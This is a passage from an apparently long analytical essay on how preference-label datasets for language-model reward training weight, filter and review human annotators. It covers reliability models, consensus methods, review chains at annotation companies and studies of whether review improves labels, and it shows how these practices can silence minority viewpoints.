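An annotator with a reliability of 0.95 gets a weight of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and one with a reliability of 0.68 gets log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. A single member of the larger camp therefore outweighs three members of the smaller camp, whose combined weight is 2.26. If all ten annotators vote with their camp on a contested item, the vote is 6–4, but the weights add up to 17.7 against 3.0, which gives the larger camp's answer odds of about 2.3 million to one.

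Most projects collect fewer labels per pair. Suppose five annotators, drawn at random from a large pool with the same two camps, judge each pair. Ignoring slips, a majority vote would record the smaller camp's answer on about 32% of contested items, because the random draw sometimes includes three or more of its members. With the weights above, the smaller camp needs four of the five annotators to win, which happens about 9% of the time.

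The smaller camp's low weight also causes errors on questions of fact. Suppose three of its members correctly choose Canberra as Australia's capital, and one member of the larger camp mistakenly chooses Sydney. All four are equally reliable on such questions, so the odds should be 361 to one in favour of Canberra, but the model's weights make them about two to one in favour of Sydney.

A manager might go further and drop every annotator whose reliability is below 75%, which would remove the entire smaller camp. Average agreement between two annotators would rise from 78% to about 90%, and kappa from 0.55 to 0.81, so the data would appear to have improved.

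Filters have a similar problem with real annotators. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested MACE, CrowdTruth and agreement scores as ways to remove spammers from fairly subjective tasks. With most of the methods, removing more annotators narrowed the range of opinions without catching spammers more accurately. Spammers' labels were often less random than those of honest annotators, so a filter for erratic labels can remove honest annotators with minority opinions instead.

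### When the effect is smaller

The example assumes that annotators split into the same two camps on every contested item. If one annotator dissents on candour, another on politics and a third on humour, each is sometimes in the minority and their estimated reliabilities move closer together.

The share of contested items matters most. This table keeps the other assumptions, so the larger camp's weight is always 2.94:

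| Contested items | Smaller camp's reliability | Weight of each vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 1.82 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | −0.36 |

With 5% of items contested, the smaller camp keeps most of its influence. With 60%, its votes count towards the answers it rejected.

If the four annotators' extra disagreements came from carelessness, 0.68 would be a fair score and they would deserve the low weight. The weights also depend on how often everyone slips at random. If that rate were 20% instead of 5%, the reliabilities would be 0.80 and 0.62, and one member of the larger camp would outvote two members of the smaller one, but not three.

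A project can avoid the effect by not letting an annotator's choices on one item affect their weight on another. This preserves a 60–40 split, but the project can no longer discount careless annotators. Estimating a separate reliability for each topic is a riskier compromise. Both camps would score 0.95 on uncontested topics, but on a topic where every item is contested, the smaller camp would score 0.05. Its weight there would be −2.94, so each of its votes would count as a full vote for the other side.

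### Less accurate, or using different criteria?

In medical statistics, Walter and Irwig (1988) warned in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that observers who agree least with the majority are not necessarily less accurate and may be using different criteria.

In one of Walter and Irwig's examples, three radiologists looked for thickening of the lung lining in chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. A model like Dawid and Skene's estimated a false alarm rate of 3.5% for the second radiologist and about 1% for the other two. It also estimated that the second radiologist missed 36% of true cases and the others about a quarter, but these estimates are too imprecise for the difference to mean much. Walter and Irwig thought the second radiologist might be less accurate or using a different diagnostic strategy. They added that the first and third might be making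 the same errors. Nobody could tell from the readings alone which explanation was right.

The same doubt applies to reliability scores for preference labels. Huang and colleagues applied the Dawid-Skene model to MultiPref, and they list cultural background, capability and attention as sources of variation in annotators' reliability. The average reliability on MultiPref was 0.646. An annotator with that score could be careless, or could be careful but hold a minority view, and the researchers did not test which. They describe the preference their method infers as a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer, but the language model still trains on at most one label per pair.

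### Testing for a single answer key

Before estimating anyone's reliability, a project could check whether a single answer key fits all the annotators. Anthropologists developed a test for this because they often question people about a culture without knowing the right answers themselves. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) sets out the underlying model, now known as cultural consensus theory.

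The model gives each person a competence, D, which is the probability that they know the answer to a question. If they don't know, they guess. With two options, someone with a competence of 0.9 is right 0.9 + 0.1/2 = 95% of the time. Two people may give the same answer because both know it or because at least one guesses luckily. Correcting for guesses gives a simple formula for persons i and j:

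2 × (share of matching answers) − 1 = D_i × D_j

If everyone shares one answer key, the corrected agreement between all pairs of people depends on just one number per person. Factor analysis can check this by breaking the table of pairwise agreement into separate patterns, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much of the agreement it accounts for. If there is a single answer key, the first eigenvalue should be several times the second, the rest should be small, and everyone should have a positive score on the first pattern.

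Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The first eigenvalue was 13.95 and the second 2.71. The estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, and the model inferred the right answer to 39 questions. It got the remaining one wrong because most students wrongly believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, which shows that a good result on the eigenvalue test doesn't protect against shared mistakes.

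They also reanalysed interviews from Guatemala about 27 diseases. The first pattern explained 69% of the variation in answers about which diseases are contagious, and the second explained 8%, so one answer key fitted well. For answers about which diseases need "cold" medicines, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative scores on the first pattern. The researchers then analysed the other 12 people alone, in case they formed a culture of their own, but again found no dominant pattern, so the lack of a shared answer key did not mean that people divided neatly into two camps.

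In the two-camp example, corrected agreement is 0.81 within each camp and 0.324 between them. This gives eigenvalues of 5.8 and 2.3, a ratio of 2.6 to one. Researchers often require at least three to one, so the test would reject a single answer key. The second pattern would also show who belongs to which camp, because one camp would have positive scores on it and the other negative. Average agreement could not reveal the camps. Ten annotators with identical values who each made mistakes 13% of the time would also agree on 78% of pairs, but they would produce only one large eigenvalue.

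The test can still miss a large minority. If the camps disagreed on 20% of items instead of 30%, the ratio would be 4.3 to one, so the data would pass a three-to-one rule. But the smaller camp's reliability would be 0.77, and one member of the larger camp would still outvote two members of the smaller one.

If one answer key does fit, the model needs few people. Romney and colleagues calculated that nine people with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence, or 23 people if their average competence is 0.5. But they intended the model for shared beliefs and thought idiosyncratic preferences would need other kinds of models.

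### Models with several answer keys

Later versions of the theory allow more than one culture. In *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014), each person follows one of several answer keys. The model jointly estimates the keys, each person's group and their competence, which it measures against their own group's key. One of the paper's examples is members of opposing political parties answering the same policy questions.

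In this model, the correlation between two people's answers is the product of each person's correlation with their own key and the correlation between the two keys. For annotators from different camps in the example, this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.324, the same figure as before. A model with two keys would therefore give all ten annotators a reliability of about 0.95.

The researcher has to choose the number of keys. One guide is the number of large eigenvalues, and Anders and colleagues also check whether data simulated from the fitted model resemble the real data. They illustrated the eigenvalue test with 15 simulated people per culture, each answering 30 questions.

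*When there is more than one answer key* (2008) found that traditional birth attendants and professionally trained ones in Matlab, Bangladesh, held different sets of beliefs about heavy bleeding after childbirth. These models can establish that two groups consistently give different answers, but which treatment stops the bleeding is a medical question that agreement within a group cannot settle. A project that gave every group its own answer key could mistake a shared error for a difference in values.

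Minority groups can have careless members too, so *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates each annotator's competence while allowing subpopulations to have different answers. In simulations, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with annotators' true competence and were about as accurate for the minority as for the majority. A model that didn't allow for different answers could have led a project to mistake good annotators who systematically disagreed for poor ones. But some items had too few minority annotators to distinguish dissent from spam, and accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% on average as the spam rate rose from 0 to 25%.

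*Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought* (Tian and Zhu, 2012) presents a method that doesn't require the number of groups in advance. Tian and Zhu argue that comparing everyone with a single gold standard underrates people who hold a reasonable but less common view. For each task, their method estimates the size of the group that gave answers similar to a given person's. It then approximates each group size as the person's reliability multiplied by the task's clarity. People score as reliable if they are usually in large groups, and tasks score as clear if the answers form a few tight clusters.

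In one study, 402 online workers completed nine tasks, such as finding images that contain sky, counting objects and choosing the most beautiful pictures. Many of the disagreements made sense. A large group did not count outer space, seen from the Moon, as sky. When asked to count the humans in a picture of 65 human-shaped drawings, some workers answered zero, presumably because drawings are not humans.

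This method still gives higher scores to people in larger groups. It always rated those who answered 65 above those who answered zero, because more people answered 65. In the two-camp example, the penalty for the smaller camp would be far milder than under Dawid-Skene. If nobody made mistakes and the method identified the groups perfectly, the smaller camp would score only about 4% lower than the larger one. But Tian and Zhu also used the scores to pick the 5, 10 or 20 most reliable people, and even a small gap in scores can exclude a whole camp from that selection.

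All these methods compare annotators' choices, so they need annotators who have judged enough of the same items. Tian and Zhu's participants each completed every task, and the paper left handling missing answers to future work. But in HelpSteer3, only a handful of the thousands of annotators judged each pair. Some newer methods do not need annotators' personal information. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), for example, groups annotators by how they label, whereas earlier clustering methods relied on details such as culture and ethnic background.

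In the two-camp example, two annotators from the same camp agree on 90.5% of pairs, and two from different camps agree on 66%. If two annotators have judged only five of the same pairs, they should agree on about 4.5 if they share a camp and 3.3 if they don't, a difference that chance can easily hide. With 50 pairs in common, the expected figures are about 45 and 33, which is usually enough to tell whether they share a camp.

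### Reversing an annotator's labels

A negative weight usually arises as a by-product of estimating reliability. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use negative weights deliberately, to recover information from annotators who consistently choose the worse option. They multiply the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a trust value, α_k, for each annotator k:

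P(annotator k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_k × (r_A − r_B)))

With a trust of 1, this is the ordinary formula, and a score gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning. With a trust of 0, the chance is 50% whatever the scores, so the annotator's labels have no effect on the reward model's scores. With a trust of −1, the same gap gives A a 27% chance, and if this annotator chooses B, training raises A's score relative to B's.

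Training adjusts the scores and trust values together. An annotator's trust rises if their labels tend to agree with the current scores, moves towards zero if their labels are unrelated to the scores, and becomes negative if their labels tend to contradict them. Pairs with large score gaps count for more.

As with Dawid-Skene, reversing every score and the trust in every annotator would explain the labels equally well, so the method has to rely on the majority to choose between the two solutions. Hosseini and colleagues start with all scores at zero and equal trust in every annotator, so the majority determines the direction of the first step, and later steps reinforce it.

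The method worked well in simulations where most of the informative annotators were reliable. It found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one adversary, but failed in all 200 with one reliable annotator and three adversaries, where it treated the adversaries as reliable and reversed the reliable annotator's labels. An adversary who reversed only a quarter or half of their answers received a trust value near zero or slightly positive, so the method discounted their labels without reversing them.

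The researchers also trained simulated robots. When one of the four annotators was an adversary, their robot succeeded at a task called Sweep-Into about 85% of the time, roughly twice the rate of the best rival method. In several comparisons with few labels, an adversary was more useful than an annotator who answered at random, because the method could learn from consistently wrong answers.

These experiments simulated every annotator as reliable, random or adversarial with respect to one true reward, so they didn't test sincere people with different values. In the original two-camp example, the smaller camp matches the larger camp's answers on 68% of pairs. Its members' trust would probably be low but positive, so their labels wouldn't be reversed, unless the contested pairs had much larger score gaps than the rest. If 60% of the pairs were contested, as might happen in a dataset about end-of-life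 care, they would match on only 41% and their trust would probably turn negative. The model would then learn the opposite of their labels, so an annotator who wanted to wait until the dying father asked would be training it to tell him without waiting.

The method could not distinguish a sincere dissenter from an adversary who made the same choices, because it uses only the choices and the annotator's identity. Factual questions could help, since an adversary who reversed every answer would choose Sydney as Australia's capital, while a sincere dissenter would choose Canberra. But a single trust value combines factual questions with questions about values.

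Hosseini and colleagues suggest extensions that would let trust vary with context and use outside information to set the direction of the reward. Letting trust vary could restore the dissenter's influence on factual questions, but it might still reverse their labels on contested ones because they oppose the majority there almost every time. Using outside information would stop a majority of adversaries from taking over, but the reward's direction on contested items would then depend on the values of whoever supplied that information.

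## Who checks annotators' work, and whose standard do they apply?

The methods described so far judge annotators by comparing their choices with each other's. Annotation companies also pay reviewers to check the work directly. These reviewers need some idea of what the right label is, and in the best-documented cases it comes from the client, the company that will use the data.

### The review chain

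Details vary, but a large project usually has about five levels. An annotator labels the items. A reviewer checks the labels, and corrects them or sends them back. A senior reviewer or auditor looks at a sample of what the reviewer has passed. A project manager decides when a batch is ready, and the client accepts or rejects it. Projects can hold annotators to a standard in several ways:

| Instrument | How it works |
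|---|---|
| Entry test | Applicants judge sample items, and the project hires those whose answers come close enough to its own |
| Gold question | The project mixes items with fixed answers into the ordinary work and scores annotators on them |
| Sampling audit | A senior reviewer judges a random share of the finished items again |
| Correction | A reviewer replaces the annotator's label |
| Rejection | A reviewer or the client sends work back, often without paying for the time it takes to redo it |
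| Escalation | An annotator or reviewer passes a doubtful item to someone higher up, whose ruling settles it |
| Removal | A manager suspends or dismisses the annotator |

Reviewers' corrections can affect the labels more drastically than any of the statistical weights. If a reviewer checks every item and overrules the annotator whenever they disagree, the final label is always the reviewer's, however reliable the annotator is. The annotator's judgement affects the data only where the reviewer defers to it or doesn't check the item.

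A sampling audit changes few labels. If 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong and an auditor checks one label in 20, the auditor will come across about 25 of the mistakes, and the other 475 or so will stay in the data. But if a few annotators made most of the 25, the manager knows whom to retrain or dismiss.

### Three levels of checking in India

*Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) describes such a chain in detail. The three researchers, all at Google, interviewed 25 annotators in India, 10 people who manage annotation work in various countries, and 12 practitioners who use labelled data. Most of the annotators labelled images and video for the car industry, for example by drawing boxes around pedestrians.

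The annotators' companies had three levels of quality control. Reviewers, one for every four or five annotators, checked every label in every file. A senior reviewer or team leader then checked a random sample, and the project manager made a final check before sending the data to the client. By that point the accuracy rate was usually around 98%, and some annotators said their companies demanded zero errors. Since the companies had no independent answer key, "accuracy" presumably meant agreement with the reviewers' reading of the client's instructions.

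One annotator reported a daily target of 65 images for annotators and 250 for reviewers. Over an eight-hour day, that gives an annotator more than seven minutes per image and a reviewer less than two. That may be enough time to review an image, because noticing a missing box takes less time than drawing one. But a reviewer checking a preference between two long answers has to read both, just as the annotator did.

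Reviewers were rarely outside experts. Companies typically promoted annotators to the job after about six months, and in one case after three. They therefore probably chose people whose own labels had satisfied earlier reviewers.

The client could also apply a standard that nobody had written down. One team labelled the grass beside a road, and the client rejected the work because the team hadn't separated dry grass from gravel, which the original guideline hadn't asked for. An annotator pointed out that the distinction sometimes made no difference. Where a fence stood beside the road, for example, the car would keep 30 centimetres away from it and never reach the grass. The annotator's superiors dismissed this as laziness.

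### Who settles a doubtful case?

For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang studied how annotators resolve their doubts. In 2019 they spent several weeks observing two companies that labelled images. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 people, mainly young residents of very poor neighbourhoods. The other, in Sofia, used around 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East. The researchers also conducted 24 interviews, some with managers at larger annotation companies and with staff at a Berlin company that uses labelled images.

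A reviewer in Buenos Aires, whom the researchers call Elisabeth, said that when she can't answer a question, she asks the team leader, who asks the quality assurance analyst, who asks the client. At both companies, annotators settled questions more by asking superiors than by discussing them with each other. When the researchers asked what "quality" meant, people at both companies and the outside managers all said, in different ways, that it meant doing what the client expects.

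Elisabeth was once certain that she was interpreting a client's instructions correctly, until the client told her team that the work was all wrong. She concluded that she had been wrong all along, not that the instructions had been unclear.

On another project, a prospective client gave the team no instructions and let it choose its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station. The annotators had to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category, and several worried that they didn't know what the client wanted. The quality assurance analyst said that they tried to guess what the client would value most.

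In Sofia, annotators sorted photographs of faces by sex, age and ethnicity. The client's list had seven ethnic groups but none specifically for people from the Middle East, where the annotators came from. Yet the annotator who ran the project said that nobody had asked him any questions about it, and the others found the work straightforward too. A team like this could reach a high kappa with categories that fit many of the faces badly.

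Some of these findings may partly reflect how Miceli and colleagues designed the study. They chose companies with traditional hierarchies because it would be easier to trace who had made each decision, so it is not very surprising that annotators took questions to their superiors. Crowdsourcing platforms, where annotators may have no team leader to ask, could work differently. Many of the annotators in Sofia also spoke limited English, the language of the interviews, and tended to give simplified answers, so "It's easy" may have been all they could comfortably say.

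The annotators generally didn't resent the client's authority, and several found the work easier with clear instructions. Deferring to the client is reasonable for most image labelling, because a company that builds a driverless car knows better than an annotator what the car has to detect. Neither study covered preference labels for language models. A client has no comparable knowledge when deciding whether a model should tell a dying father how long he has left.

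### Learning to predict the reviewer

Annotators have good reasons to give the answer they expect a reviewer to approve. In the Indian companies, reviewers sent mistakes back for annotators to fix the next morning. The repeated work didn't count towards the daily target, and the company didn't pay for extra hours. The targets also rose, and one annotator's went from 30 images a day to 40, then 50, then 65. An annotator who disagreed with a reviewer therefore lost time even if the reviewer was mistaken.

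Payment per task makes the incentive easy to calculate. Suppose Mei earns $3 for each comparison the reviewer accepts and nothing for the rest. Mei prefers answer A but thinks there is a 70% chance that the reviewer prefers B. Choosing A would earn $0.90 on average and choosing B would earn $2.10, regardless of which answer Mei prefers.

The threat of removal has a similar effect. In the earlier example of two camps of annotators, members of the smaller camp match the larger camp's answers 68% of the time. Suppose the project gives everyone 50 gold questions with the same mix of contested and uncontested items, uses the larger camp's answers as the key, and removes anyone who scores below 80%. A member of the smaller camp who answers sincerely has about a 4% chance of staying, while one who works out how the larger camp would answer, and answers the same way, can stay indefinitely. Since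 annotators usually can't tell which items are gold questions, the safest course is to answer every item as the larger camp would.

The resulting data would look excellent. Kappa would be high, the Dawid-Skene model would estimate that every annotator is reliable, and a test for a single answer key would indicate that one exists. No statistical method could recover the smaller group's preferences, because nobody would have recorded them.

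It is not known how often annotators in preference labelling suppress their own preferences in favour of what they think the client wants. The annotators at the petrol station guessed at a client's wishes, but they were trying to win a contract and had no preferences of their own to suppress.

### InstructGPT and Anthropic's first assistant

Two preference datasets from 2022 are still among the best documented, and their makers chose annotators in nearly opposite ways. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful answers. Besides applying the 75% agreement cutoffs, they scored candidates' own answers to delicate prompts out of 7, with a soft cutoff at 6, and asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise offensive speech.

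The researchers then made the final choice subjectively. Only the question about topics and groups let candidates point to knowledge that the researchers might lack. The other tests measured candidates against the researchers' judgement.

Annotators screened for agreement with the researchers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same vendors, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. This doesn't prove that screening lowered agreement, since the groups may have differed in other ways or judged different material. Both groups preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 at about the same rate.

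Anthropic's researchers largely let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that the researchers hoped varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking. Annotators held conversations with the model and chose between two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful and honest reply for one dataset, while for the other they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

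The researchers checked samples of annotators' writing instead of testing their agreement. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its replies better. They checked only the most prolific annotators, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. Those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied joined a select group that worked on the rest of the project. The researchers also banned a few people for very poor work.

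Anthropic's annotators also had to meet a standard, but it applied to their writing. Each of the 20 or so supplied about 4% of the data on average, and the researchers gave every comparison they kept equal weight. These annotators' preferences therefore counted for more than other annotators' because they supplied more comparisons, although no reviewer had decided that they should.

The researchers later found that they agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time, a rate they called poor. That is a kappa of about 0.26 if each reply in a pair was equally likely to win. A 75% cutoff like InstructGPT's would probably have excluded many of these annotators, although the two projects used different tasks. Some of the disagreement was certainly error. The annotators often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, and the researchers hadn't expected them to check many facts. But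 some of it could equally have been a difference of opinion, because the researchers had left the meaning of "helpful" open.

### Consensus meetings at a Google contractor

More recent accounts of language-model work come mainly from journalists. In September 2025, Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic employees for the Guardian. GlobalLogic supplies annotators to Google. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces the article, which quotes Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work.

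One annotator described a task much like preference labelling, in which she chose the one of two answers to a prompt that better followed the guidelines and rated it for violations. Other annotators then judged the same item, and if they disagreed, they held a "consensus meeting" to adjudicate. In her experience, the more domineering annotator bullied the other into changing their answer. Casilli told the Guardian that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway such decisions.

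If a project keeps only the answers given after the meeting, the dataset will show two annotators who agree, and a Dawid-Skene model will wrongly count their agreement as evidence of accuracy, just as it would if one had copied the other.

Annotators also told Bansal that guidelines changed too quickly to apply consistently. Under guidelines GlobalLogic issued in April 2025, an answer no longer violated the safety rules by repeating hate speech or sexually explicit material that the user had entered first. Rachael Sawyer, an annotator, said answers that had been unacceptable a year earlier became "perfectly permissible". Google said its policies on hate speech had not changed. An annotator who disagreed with the new rule would have had to apply it anyway or be marked wrong.

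The people checking an answer also did not always know the subject. In December 2024, Google told contractors to stop skipping prompts for lack of expertise, and instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. One of GlobalLogic's better-paid "super raters" had recently had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics, despite having "no knowledge" of either.

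Google says these ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, the ratings are not the labels that train Gemini's reward model. The annotator who described the meetings said they had no idea how Google used their work.

### OpenAI's contractors

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published two reports based on leaked documents and interviews. The first, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to be asking for, and then rates and critiques a set of answers. The summaries could help to explain disagreements. If one annotator summarised "Tell me about Mercury" as a question about the planet and another as a question about the element, a reviewer would know that they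 had judged the answers against different questions.

An instruction guide says that an excellent answer should understand the user's intent, give accurate help, and be clear, natural and "appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and not to present itself as human. These aims are sensible, but applying them is different from choosing the answer one likes. An annotator who finds a very warm reply to the question about the dying father more comforting might have to mark it down. The guide also tells contractors to escalate tasks that raise possible safety concerns or contain personal information.

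*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes the reviewers who check other contractors' work. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, and one of the reviewers' jobs is to catch those who use AI to do their work, since the company is paying for human judgement. The reviewers' instructions describe AI-detection software as unreliable and forbid its use. Reviewers must instead judge the overall pattern of someone's work, including signs such as repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and finishing very quickly.

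The document also says, "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI," because people could hide it more easily if they knew what reviewers were looking for. That is probably true, but it leaves an honest annotator whose style looks suspicious unable to find out what to change or to answer the accusation. One contractor told Cox that colleagues often post examples in a Slack channel and ask whether they are AI, and that the answer is usually yes. Without examples whose origin is known, the reviewers' agreement doesn't show whether they are good at spotting AI or too ready to see it.

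Some of the misconduct is real. One contractor admitted using AI and showed what they said was their termination letter, which mentioned the "authenticity" of their work. Another person, who had trained models for several companies, said they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. The documents and interviews do not show how many of the people it removes are innocent.

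### Standards that annotators can't see

Annotators find it harder to predict a reviewer's answer when nobody explains the standard. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) and its partners surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Only 14% of respondents said the metrics they had to meet to stay in good standing were completely clear. Half called them somewhat unclear, and 36% very unclear. Some said they couldn't learn from a reviewer's rejection because they got no explanation.

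A worker in Texas said her employer expected 97% accuracy, measured against documents that didn't cover the range of AI answers she had to rate. Another worker's employer graded people weekly with special quality-control tasks but didn't train them for the more complicated work.

One former worker for Outlier, a platform for AI training tasks, was an expert in business and had an answer marked down by a reviewer who was not. The worker could appeal, but managers often discouraged appeals because they took too much labour. The advice was to raise the average score by doing more good work. This protects the annotator's record, but the reviewer's decision stands and any mistake stays in the data. The worker also complained that the projects were subjective "but they like to say it is objective".

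In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended from work, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. One worker was suspended for three months for violating unspecified guidelines, until a manager intervened. The worker suspected that an automated system had flagged them without good reason. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, said that platforms withhold their reasons to avoid helping scammers. OpenAI's reviewers had the same explanation for keeping quiet.

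The survey's percentages are not reliable estimates for preference annotators, because the respondents did many kinds of work, including rating search results and screening videos, and people with complaints may have been more willing to answer a union's questions. Still, the individual accounts show how a reviewer's mistake can go uncorrected.

### What companies disclose

Interviews can reveal practices that no company would put in a technical paper, such as the pressure in a consensus meeting. A leaked instruction is strong evidence of what managers told reviewers to do, but weaker evidence that the reviewers did it. Researchers can't learn from either source how often reviewers overrule a sincere preference, or whether the labels trained a reward model. They would need the original labels, every later change and the reason for each change.

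Companies rarely disclose who checks annotators' work or what standard they apply. Chalkidis found that developers were mostly open about the format they used to collect preferences, but disclosed much less about how they trained annotators or filtered the data. Lambert points out that outsiders can't check whether a finished model behaves as the instructions to annotators specified. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, but OpenAI doesn't publish how it turns this into instructions for the people who compare answers.

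Chalkidis's list of ten questions for developers leaves out who reviews annotators' labels and who settles their disagreements. Miceli and colleagues had proposed in 2020 that every dataset's documentation answer both questions. They also suggested that clients record their instructions to annotators and how the project resolved ambiguous cases. With such a record, a researcher could see whether the annotators had agreed about the dying father from the start or only after someone told them the answer.

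## Do review and filtering make the labels better?

To find out whether review improves labels, researchers need each label from before and after review, and a correct answer to compare both versions with. Clients normally receive only the reviewed version. In *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) obtained both versions through a software company that handles many annotation projects. They ran their experiment as ordinary client work so that the annotation companies would be unlikely to notice it.

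### Before and after review

The annotators outlined surgical instruments in frames from videos of keyhole surgery. The study involved 216 annotators and 34 reviewers at four companies, plus 708 annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. The 924 annotators labelled 57,648 images. At the companies, reviewers checked every image and changed whatever they thought was wrong, while Mechanical Turk had no review step.

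Rädsch and colleagues also varied the instructions. The shortest version had 168 words, the middle one 446, and the longest 961 words plus example pictures. Each annotator used only one version, and reviewers used the same version as the annotators they checked.

The main measure was the Dice score, which is twice the area where two outlines overlap, divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 1 means the annotator's outline matches the reference outline exactly. With the two longer sets of instructions, review left the median score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. With the shortest set, review did not substantially improve the score at any of the four companies.

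The researchers also counted severe errors, meaning images where someone had missed an instrument or outlined something that wasn't one:

| Company | Shortest instructions, before review | After review | Longest instructions, before review | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 17% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 22% | 28% | 14% | 11% |
| 3 | 21% | 19% | 16% | 12% |
| 4 | 18% | 17% | 9% | 9% |

With the shortest instructions, the average error rate across the four companies was about 20% both before and after review. With the longest, it was about 12% even before review. At Company 2, review with the shortest instructions made the errors more common, perhaps because the reviewers had only the same 168 words as the annotators. The companies received the shortest version first and the longest last, so growing familiarity with the project may explain part of the improvement.

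Medians can hide how review affects the worst work. On a second measure, which compares the edges of the outlines, the median was already at least 0.97 out of 1 before review, so there was little to improve. But review at Company 2 raised the 25th-percentile score from 0.66 to 0.92 with the middle instructions, and lowered it from 0.61 to 0.49 with the shortest ones.

Company 4's finished outlines were clearly better than Company 1's with both of the longer sets of instructions, even though its reviewers changed about one image in ten and Company 1's changed about one in three. Review was most likely to help when instruments were underexposed, crossed each other or were partly hidden, and the researchers suggest that companies focus their reviewers on such images.

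Review may also make annotators more careful from the start, which a before-and-after comparison can't measure. The companies' annotators knew that someone would check their work. About 20% of the images from Mechanical Turk were spam, compared with none of the companies' images. The companies also hired and supervised people differently, so the threat of review is only one possible reason. The companies charged between 24.5% and 81.5% of what the same images cost on Mechanical Turk.

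These results are only partial evidence about preference labels. An instrument has an edge, so moving a line closer to it improves the label, whatever the reviewer's opinions are. The study probably applies to preference labels that depend on facts, such as the choice between Canberra and Sydney. For the question about the dying father, researchers could count how many labels the reviewers changed but not how many they improved. The finding about instructions also applies only in part, because a guideline on candour would decide the answer for the annotators, unlike a guideline on whether a transparent tube counts as an instrument.

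### Changing one's mind for a good reason

A reviewer usually works alone, whereas in adjudication people who disagree can show each other what they have seen. Doctors have studied this most carefully and found that people can reach agreement in several ways, some of which are better evidence than others that the final label is right.

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) asked three retina specialists to grade 1,958 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Each specialist first graded the photographs alone on a five-point scale. The three then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until they all agreed.

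Working alone, the specialists each found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that they later classed as moderate or worse in discussion. A majority vote of the three identified 88.1%, and the remaining 11.9% were identified only through discussion.

These percentages treat the specialists' final verdict as the truth, so discussion scores 100% by definition. The errors that came up in discussion are a better reason to trust it. Some specialists had mistaken dust on the camera lens for signs of disease, and the same dust appeared in many photographs. Others had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, which a specialist can see on a second look when a colleague points them out.

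The researchers also trained a computer program, almost entirely on grades that nobody had adjudicated, and then gave it sharper images. Its AUC for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the adjudicated grades, but by less than 1% when measured against the majority vote. Sharper images should make tiny lesions easier to find, so the adjudicated grades probably reflected the lesions more accurately than the majority vote did. However, the researchers had used other adjudicated grades to tune the program, which may have favoured that result.

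The specialists resolved many other disagreements by agreeing on more precise definitions, without noticing anything new in the photograph. They had been unsure, for instance, whether an image with numerous haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease, because the official definitions were ambiguous. Shared definitions make grades easier to compare, but three other specialists might have chosen different ones.

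People can also agree by deferring to someone senior. *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity* (2025) reports that paired retina fellows graded images of 50 eyes, and a senior specialist settled their discrepancies every week. After eight meetings, the fellows' kappa for severity was 0.91. They may have learned to recognise signs they had been missing, or just how this particular specialist liked to grade. Kappa would rise in either case, but comparing the fellows' later grades with those of a senior specialist they had never met would help to show which had happened.

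Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, designed discussions that made deference less likely. Online workers judged either whether texts were sarcastic, which is partly subjective, or whether a text stated a particular relation, such as one between a person and a place. The relation task has a right answer. The researchers put workers who disagreed into groups of three, always split two to one. The workers had pseudonyms and argued by text message over two rounds. Each then chose a final answer without seeing the others' new answers, and could call the case "irresolvable" instead of picking a side.

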